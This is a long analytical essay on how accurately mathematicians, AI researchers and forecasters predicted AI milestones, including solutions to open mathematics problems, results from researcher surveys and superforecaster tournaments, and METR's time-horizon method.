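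Bloom didn't forecast how many would be solved, so the 17 that were don't show he was wrong. They also don't show that he ranked the problems well. To judge that, we would need the solve rate for the same model, with the same budget, on the 587 problems he left out (his 68 conjectures come from 65 of the 652). An earlier AI system attempted 353 statements of Erdős problems, chosen only because somebody had already translated them into the Lean proof language, and settled nine, or 2.5%. GPT-6 Astra settled a similar share of Bloom's list, 3%, but it is a newer system, so its greater ability may have offset the greater difficulty of his problems.

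The 68 conjectures varied widely in difficulty for GPT-6 Astra. It settled number 74 in all six attempts, once for only $47, while most of the others remained unsolved after two to five attempts each. Problem 74 is about colouring the points of a network so that linked points always have different colours. The question is whether a network can need infinitely many colours when every finite part of it is very close to needing only two. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that it could. GPT-6 Astra gave an elementary proof that three colours are enough if the finite parts are close enough to needing two.

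A second solution settled what was probably the oldest open Erdős problem. In 1931, Erdős asked how small the largest number can be in a set of n whole numbers if no two different subsets have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) work, with a largest number of 2ⁿ⁻¹, and Erdős conjectured that nobody could improve on this by more than a constant factor. The best earlier construction reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be made as small as one likes. It succeeded in two of four attempts, and the successful attempts cost $405 and $1,384. A leading specialist had put both problems in the same top group, but the cheapest solution to one cost nearly nine times as much as the cheapest solution to the other.

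Some of the 68 conjectures are also closely related. Seven are about Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new idea might settle several of them. Three others each propose a different one of the three possible values for the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that points one unit apart always have different colours, so a proof of any one would settle all three. The number settled is therefore likely to rise in jumps, as it did in October.

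In the second round of First Proof, the challenge built from mathematicians' unpublished research, the organisers ran four AI systems on ten problems. About thirty referees judged the resulting 39 proofs without knowing who had produced them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The success rate was much higher than for the Erdős problems partly because the contributors had already solved every problem with a short proof, though First Proof also accepts proofs in ordinary language and lets referees ask for revisions. A known three-page proof shows that a problem is within reach of existing methods. Bloom had no such information about the Erdős problems, and problem 74 could easily have looked as hopeless as the others.

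### The wave of October 2026

On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 results from about 4,000 problems it had tried, and they go far beyond what the earlier benchmarks cover. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are spread out, is the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin sliver near the edge of the possible region. Leech and colleagues also describe a proof that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a question still open after mathematicians settled the whole-number version in 1970.

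The three mathematicians on the editorial board of FrontierMath: Open Problems had recently published their expectations, and some can already be checked. Dan Romik of the University of California, Davis predicted at least one dramatic AI result within a year, and one came within months. He also expected that for at least the next year, AI's breakthrough proofs would be fairly short and lean heavily towards counterexamples and rare objects. This was reasonable because AI's best-known results up to then were counterexamples, but the proof about the zeta function is neither short nor a counterexample, and only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) are counterexamples. djbinder later counted results on the 300 most-discussed open problems and found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's solutions and a quarter of people's solutions over the previous decade.

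Daniel Litt expected a run of mostly "easy" solutions to the benchmark's problems over the following months and years, and then a lull. Bloom expected batches of solutions with long gaps between them. Both were right about the burst, but it is too early to tell whether a lull will follow. Bloom also observed that AI had so far relied on existing ideas and techniques, often in unexpected ways, and wondered whether it could develop new ones. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate the best answer to a problem. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

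Many mathematicians had not expected anything like this so soon. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after the release. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought the zeta-function result was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer, who found one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that seemed to him as far apart as they could be, wrote that he was "stunned".

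Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, was less surprised. He saw almost all the major open problems in his field on the list, but wrote that he "had expected this day to arrive, but maybe something like one year later". He also found one of the answers, that the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture is false, "not so surprising, perhaps". He had tried ChatGPT many times without success on another problem, about a group known as Thompson's F. Those failures could easily have persuaded him that the problem was too hard for AI in general, rather than just for the version he had.

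These reactions show that many specialists were surprised, but not what probabilities they would have given the month before. Specialists chose whether to write in, and those who had expected the results had less reason to do so. The reasons for surprise also differed. Santens was surprised that anybody could prove this theorem, while Wu was mainly surprised by the timing.

Some experts were also wrong about the order of results. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined a proof of the zeta-function result that didn't also prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof of the smaller result came first, and a proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

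### Important problems weren't safer

The significance levels in FrontierMath: Open Problems measure how important a problem is, rather than how hard it is. A "breakthrough", for example, is a result that a typical mathematician would want to know about even if it was outside their own area. Mathematicians often talk about the most important open problems and the hardest ones as if they were the same, but a very important problem can have a short solution that everybody missed.

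OpenAI's release allows a rough test of whether a problem's importance predicts AI's success on it. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, based on language models' pairwise comparisons, and warns that the ranking doesn't forecast which problems will be solved next. Leech and colleagues count 90 problems from a ProofAtlas top 500 among OpenAI's 372 successes. If OpenAI tried all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, compared with 8% (282) of the other 3,500 problems it tried. If it tried fewer, the gap is wider.

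So the model did at least twice as well on the "important" problems as on the rest, which doesn't support the expectation that AI would be less likely to solve important problems. These figures don't establish that importance makes problems easier, because OpenAI may have given famous problems more computing time or picked the important problems that looked most promising. It also did not use its standard procedure for the zeta-function result.

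djbinder's count points the same way. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. At the average rate for those 34 years, we would expect fewer than half a solution in six months, so a forecast from the human record would have been too low by a factor of more than 60. His ranking measures attention, which draws in both mathematicians and AI companies, so it can't show that the 32 were easier than the other 68 or than the thousands of problems lower down.

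Attention might also help AI more directly. A famous problem usually has a large literature of partial results and related methods, so a model trained on it has more to combine than it would for an obscure question. This may partly explain the 18%, but nobody can separate this effect from that of extra effort without knowing how much computing each problem received.

Specialists may misjudge such problems because they don't anticipate solutions that take a different route. The question about equations with solutions in fractions had stayed open because nobody could find a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions. OpenAI's model avoided that step, so a specialist who judged the problem by how hard that formula is to find would have overestimated its difficulty. Most people who worked on either of the two problems wouldn't have thought to use Sauer's technique,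 which began in ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over a long time), so they couldn't have taken it into account when they judged how far away a solution was.

This might also explain why the contributors to Open Problems distrusted their time guesses. A mathematician can't estimate how long a solution will take without knowing roughly what it looks like, and nobody knows that about an open problem.

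### The failures nobody lists

In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems with no progress on the main question for at least ten years. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. If OpenAI had tried 20 problems, the model solved half of them, but if it had tried 2,000, a mathematician who predicted that the model would fail on each one would have been right 99.5% of the time.

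The solve rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October rate was 9%, far below the 45% from one of its earlier announcements. A newer model is unlikely to be five times worse, so the earlier list was probably shorter and better suited to the model. In August, a writer in Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it had tried. Without the lists of attempted problems, we can't tell which of these rates a mathematician should have predicted.

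Some researchers report everything they tried. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a team that used AlphaEvolve, a Google system, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. With such a record, researchers could test specialists' predictions by asking them to sort the problems into these three groups beforehand and counting how many they placed correctly.

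Unequal effort causes a similar bias. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a famous problem on each attempt and a 20% chance of solving an obscure one. If a company makes 20 independent attempts at the famous problem and one at the obscure problem, its chance of solving the famous one rises to 64%, while its chance of solving the obscure one stays at 20%. An expert who correctly said that the famous problem was harder would then probably appear to be wrong. Unequal human effort creates the same bias, because hundreds of mathematicians may have failed to solve a problem that has been open for 50 years, or only three may have tried.

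OpenAI's October release is better than most in this respect because the company gave the total, about 4,000. But Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, objected that OpenAI had not shared basic information about how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results.

The roughly 3,600 problems the model failed to solve would help answer this question more than the 372 it solved. If OpenAI published the list of failures, with the computing time spent on each problem, specialists who hadn't followed the results could look at a mixed sample from their own fields and try to pick out the problems the model had solved. It would be too late for a true forecast, and some of the specialists would have heard about the solutions. But the test would show whether the model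 failed on the problems that mathematicians consider hard.

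## How well have experts forecast when AI would reach milestones?

Mathematicians have seldom said when they expected AI to reach a milestone. AI researchers have given dates in surveys since 2016, and skilled forecasters have joined them in tournaments and panels. Some of these dates can now be checked. Most of those for mathematics were far too late, and those for language were often too late, but several for games and one for a household robot were too early. The experts predicted the order of mathematical milestones quite well, but they were poor at predicting whether a mathematical or a physical milestone would come first.

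### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016, Katja Grace of the research project AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and 352 replied. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median answers with what had happened. By his count, AI had reached 11 of the milestones, or 10 without writing a high-school history essay, the most debatable case. Six milestones had come before the date by which the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of reaching them, and six had come after it or were overdue. Only one, beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, had missed the date by which the researchers gave AI a 90% chance.

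Grace asked the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time the researchers forecast badly. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates and none came later. The researchers expected AI to play poker at championship level in 2027, but Alexander's judges agreed that it had done so in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

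| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not by 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
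| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The first group may have been lucky. Alexander suspects that people asked about a hard but possible task give a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 22 were exactly five or ten years away. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date became three years later, despite six years of AI progress. An answer of "about six years" for school essays was right in 2016 but would have been badly wrong in 2022.

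Neither survey predicted well which milestones AI would reach first. Alexander puts the correlation between the 2022 forecasts and what AI achieved first at only 0.1 to 0.2. For the 2016 survey, the correlation between the ranking of its 32 dates and which milestones AI had reached by 2023 is about 0.2. If we pick one milestone that AI had reached and one that it had not, the 2016 researchers gave the earlier date to the one it had reached 62% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for random guessing. Their dates were about right on average but did little to predict the order, partly because so many milestones had the same date.

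The milestone in the table's last row has changed the 2016 survey's record more than any other since Alexander graded it. The researchers expected AI to prove theorems fit for a top journal last of all the milestones, in half a century, and AI did it 40 years earlier than they predicted. The 2022 respondents made their largest revision here, predicting a date 29 years earlier than the 2016 forecast, but that was still 11 years too late.

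### Theorems before wiring

Grace's third survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new home in 17 years, prove theorems fit for a top journal in 22 and solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 27. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The respondents had expected AI to wire homes before it solved such problems, but robot electricians do not yet exist.

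The mathematical part of that order has been more accurate. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, before they proved important new theorems, and the Millennium problems came after that. The 2016 researchers also placed a student competition, the Putnam, ahead of research mathematics, but they put 15 years between the two. The 2023 respondents put five years between an ordinary top-journal theorem and a Millennium problem. In reality, AI systems went from Olympiad gold to Navier–Stokes in 14 months.

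Even people who follow AI closely had trouble keeping up with its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions its author made in mid-January for the end of the year. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. By the summer the author thought this prediction had clearly failed, but on closer inspection found the case more ambiguous. Whatever the journals decide, the September and November results have since removed most of the doubt that AI can do mathematics at that level.

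In December 2024, a fourth survey asked 1,580 researchers about an unsolved problem of this kind (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That was about 28 years too late. The forecast fits an old joke that Alexander repeats as "Platt's Law", after Charles Platt, who noticed that people always predict transformative AI is about 30 years away.

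### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers may know too little about forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a comparison, because it asked specialists and superforecasters the same questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI tests, and the table shows the probability that each group gave to the actual outcome.

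| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were badly surprised by the Olympiad result. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance (about 1 in 43), just over a quarter of the other group's 8.6% (about 1 in 12). All four events happened, so we can't tell from the results whether either group ranked them correctly by likelihood.

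Enthusiasm as well as knowledge may explain why the experts forecast AI more accurately. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where the specialists again expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The climate and AI specialists were different people, but a tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field would explain both results. Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate.

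Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation, while the best group of participants beat the worst by only 0.18 standard deviations. But the median did not clearly beat a program that simply continued existing trends.

Superforecasters may no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked members of a newer panel to rate, on a ten-level scale, how large an effect AI would have on society by 2040. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that superforecasters raised their average by 0.39 levels and experts by 0.20. In the second survey, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability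 in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030.

### What one early solution says about a 60% forecast

That newer panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), made up of 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave less than 30%, and another quarter gave more than 81%. They answered in August and September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025), about a year before the Navier–Stokes solution.

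The 60% forecast wasn't wrong, because it meant the event was more likely than not, and the event happened. Its Brier score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, better than the 0.49 that a 30% forecast would have scored. One success is weak evidence about whether 60% or 90% was the right number, because a success was just 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely under the higher forecast.

The speed of the solution is more informative. If the median expert thought a first solution was equally likely in each year the problems stayed open, a 60% chance over 15 years implies about 6% a year, since 0.94¹⁵ is about 0.4. The first solution came after roughly one year. Someone who had given that year a 50% chance would have assigned about eight times as much probability to what happened. Experts who expected AI to improve steadily should have put less than 6% on the first year, so the result was probably more surprising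 to them than this estimate suggests.

This 6% is inferred from a forecast about 2040, but Todd, who is on the panel, put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He now calls that estimate "woefully off".

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds less evidence about forecasters than a second independent test would. Once a model can solve one such problem, a forecaster should expect more solutions, so failing to foresee two within three months may reflect a single misjudgment about how good models had become. The proof does help address the concern that we notice only the famous problems that happened to be easy for AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still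 expected it in 2035. By then they had had more than a month to consider OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, released in September, and its proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, released in early October. Some of them may not have updated an old prediction, which is a common problem on forecasting sites.

The forecasts also differ in ways that wording can't explain, and who answered seems to have mattered more than the exact question. LEAP's question counted substantial help from AI. The Metaculus question has much stricter conditions, which should make its date later, yet its median was 2035, while the LEAP experts gave only a 60% chance by 2040. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave even later dates.

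### Forecasts a year or two ahead

Shorter-term forecasts should be easier, and the survey about 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed came close on most benchmarks. Part of that success came from people who answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* separates their answers from the earlier ones. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, which was already higher than the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025.

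The forecasters also ranked most of the benchmarks correctly by score, but this took no skill. When they answered, the best scores were 55% on software repairs, 35% on security tasks, 24.5% on computer use and 2% on mathematics. They predicted that this order would stay the same, and only software repairs and security tasks swapped places. Epoch AI found that the security forecasts were too low partly because some people expected AI companies to hide high scores, since such scores might suggest that a model was dangerous.

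These 421 people were not typical. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The LEAP experts were more cautious, and their benchmark forecasts have proved too low. Their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75%, but according to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. On a set of hard programming-contest problems, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on this test by 2030. That minimum is only seven points above the 2025 score.

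In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of just over three hours.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people before 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than those who expected it later. By Todd's informal reckoning, heads of AI companies were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. He thinks that what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen. They were still closer than most experts, but Todd picked the forecasts himself, and a full count of their statements might show them to be less accurate.

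### Why mathematics came early and laundry late

The experts surveyed expected AI to learn the tasks that people find easier first, so they expected it to fold a shirt before it proved a new theorem. Their forecasts were furthest off where the difficulty for humans and machines differs most. Five of the six milestones that arrived ahead of the 2016 forecasts involved language or code. Of the five that were overdue in 2023, three were video games and the others were laundry and telephone banking. Telephone banking was the only language task among the overdue milestones.

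One likely reason is that a computer can check a proof or run a program within seconds, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. A robot learns more slowly because it has to pick up the shirt each time. People have also written down an enormous amount of mathematics and code for models to learn from, but there is no comparable record of how people handle cloth. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the Riemann proof when he says its methods should improve AI at anything "you can definitely test".

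Forecasters also misread the shape of progress on benchmarks. Todd admits he had not appreciated how steady improvement looks when scores start near zero. If a model solves 2% of a test whose problems are all equally hard for AI, and its successors gain 1.5 units of ability a year in the logistic formula with a = 1, they will score 8%, 29%, 65% and 89% over the next four years. Someone who assumes that the first year's six-point gain will repeat each year will expect only 26% in the fourth year. The same method gives forecasts that are too high near the top of the curve, where each extra unit of ability adds few points. This may be part of why the 2025 forecast for software repairs was too high.

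Some of the overdue milestones might already have been feasible. The surveys asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, but Alexander could only count tasks that somebody had done. Little money goes into beating people at Angry Birds, so a failure to do it by 2023 is rather weak evidence that it was still too hard. This explanation doesn't apply to folding laundry, which would be worth a lot of money to whoever managed it first.

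Forecasters can be right about what AI models can do and still misjudge how quickly people will pay for them or worry about them. The 2025 forecasters expected three leading AI companies to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the total was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

### Wording and shared errors

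Some of these forecasts depended on how the survey phrased the question. In 2016, Grace asked one set of questions about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another about when they could do every occupation. She considered these nearly the same question, but the median answers were 2061 and 2138. The 77-year gap is larger than most of the errors in this history, which suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind before they were asked.

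The people who report a forecast can also misinterpret the question. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the chances of the three outcomes. These can be very different. If everyone is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the chance that most of the panel will choose it is close to zero. The Institute corrected its report after readers objected.

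*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract people who are excited about AI. However, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. Too many enthusiasts also would not explain why the forecast dates for mathematics were decades too late, since enthusiasts would have made them too early.

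LEAP's 339 experts are likely to make similar errors because they read much the same papers and try the same models. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of 0.3 (an invented but modest figure), the average of all 339 forecasts would be about as accurate as the average from three or four equally skilled experts with independent errors, and adding more experts would hardly help.

The tournament's four AI results are closer to one test than to four, because anybody who underestimated how fast language models would improve was bound to be too low on all of them. The results also all came from the same few years of unusually rapid progress. If progress slows, forecasters who have learned to make their predictions a few years more optimistic could be too high on every question at once.

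## Can expert difficulty judgments anchor forecasts of AI capability?

Experts who date an AI milestone have to judge both how hard it is and how fast AI is improving. Forecasters can split the job by asking experts only about the difficulty and taking the speed from measurements of AI models:

1. Put a set of tasks on a difficulty scale.
2. For each model, find the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time.
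3. Measure how fast that point moves as new models come out.
4. Place the target task on the same scale and work out when the moving point will reach it.

Experts contribute mainly in step 4, by placing the target on the scale. The best-known scale is the time a skilled person needs for the task, which METR uses for its time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the method but quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

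### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people about a second and the longest about 30 hours. For example, picking the shell script out of four files takes 3 seconds, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

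Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic formula of item response theory, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but people's working times fix the difficulty in advance, whereas item response theory would estimate it from the models' results.

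Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. That corresponds to a β of about 0.6 with base-2 logarithms. A model with an 8-hour horizon would have a 65% chance of success on a 4-hour task, 50% on an 8-hour one and 35% on a 16-hour one.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

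### How much human time explains

In the original data, human time explained about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models, a correlation of about −0.9. This is far stronger than most of the links between human and AI difficulty described earlier. Much of the strength comes from the wide range of task lengths, since a 30-hour task is about 100,000 times as long as a one-second one. Averaging over many models also strengthens the correlation by reducing noise.

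Human completion time predicts AI success much less well among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, each doubling did add roughly the same amount of difficulty. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to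 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. One possible reason difficulty rose so little in the 2-to-30-minute range is that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's human testers spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### Estimated and measured times

METR uses expert estimates where it has no reliable measurements of how long a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates. The share is much higher for long tasks, and METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Forecasts of what AI will do next depend mainly on these long tasks.

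Kwa and colleagues checked such estimates on a small scale using SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs. Annotators had sorted the repairs by how long they thought an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting familiar with the code, and METR then timed contractors on six of them.

| Annotators' group | Estimate used | Tasks timed | Average measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 4 | 32.9 minutes |
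| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 2 | 131.6 minutes |

The estimate for the short repairs was too low by a factor of eight, while the estimate for the long repairs was nearly right. Six tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, and the contractors hadn't spent the few hours with the code that the annotators assumed they had.

How long a task takes depends heavily on how well the person knows the project. On repairs to METR's own software, its maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Models failed this task in all of about 30 attempts, which is surprising for a five-minute task but less so for a 93-minute one. Across these repairs, AI results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times. A maintainer may therefore estimate their own time correctly and still put the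 task in the wrong place on METR's scale.

If one expert underestimates the length of every task, including the target, by the same factor, the forecast date doesn't change. The model's horizon and the target's length both shrink by that factor, so the number of doublings between them stays the same. The date also doesn't change if the expert consistently exaggerates the ratios between task lengths. If the estimates turn every true doubling in length into a quadrupling, the target looks twice as many doublings away, but the horizon also seems to double twice as fast.

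Mixing two difficulty scales can distort a forecast. With the annotators' times, the horizon on software repairs doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators' underestimates for short repairs may explain part of the gap. A forecaster who applied the 70-day trend to a target timed by METR's method could predict that AI would reach it far too early.

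### What a wrong estimate costs

The time until a model reaches the target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target length / current horizon)

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27, so on this trend a model would have an even chance of completing a month-long task about nine and a half months later. If the task really takes 334 hours, that date would be about 3.6 months later still.

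| Error in the task's length | Error in the date if horizons double every 7 months | Error if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 7 months | 3.6 months |
| Factor of 5 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Factor of 10 | 23 months | 12 months |
| Factor of 18 (the largest gap between contractors and maintainers) | 29 months | 15 months |

If an expert misjudges a problem's difficulty by a factor of ten, the forecast date shifts by a year, and by less if AI improves faster. The same error would make the expert useless for setting an exam's pass mark. The mathematicians who distrusted their own guesses of how long open problems would take could be wrong by that much and still give a usable date, if their problems lay on this scale and followed this trend.

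Errors in the trend shift the forecast date more than errors in expert judgments of task length, and the shift grows with the distance to the target. A year's work of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings beyond a 27-hour horizon, or 22 months away on the assumed trend. If the horizon actually doubles every 7.2 months, the date moves back another 22 months. An expert would have to misjudge the task's length by a factor of 74 to shift the date as much.

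Errors in the human times seem to affect the trend very little. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis under various assumptions about those errors, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons were more sensitive. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress at the current rate. Allowing for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, or one to two months of progress. ErnestScribbler couldn't test with METR's data whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

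The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a target six doublings away, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast date forward by almost seven months.

### How the extrapolations have done

Two trends in the 2025 paper imply quite different forecasts for November 2026. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the long-run doubling time of 207 days implies a horizon of about 13 hours. The 143-day doubling time among models from 2024 implies about 31 hours, much closer to the measured 27. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the recent trend because it came from so few models, and nobody could have known in 2025 that it would be more accurate. The comparison is also inexact because METR has changed its tasks.

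Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below about 40. The next month, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. The November figure makes the January forecast look more accurate than the revised one, at least for public models. But the revised forecast was for tasks like those in METR's old set, and the tasks in the new set may be harder for AI than old ones of the same length.

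The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate, that range covers 13 months of progress. Few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR later warned that horizons above 16 hours measured with the old task set were unreliable.

### Tasks that don't fit the scale

METR's original tasks are tidier than most work. A program scores each answer, nobody else is involved, and the environment changes little unless the model acts on it. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an environment that changes on its own or the potential for irreversible mistakes. These tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

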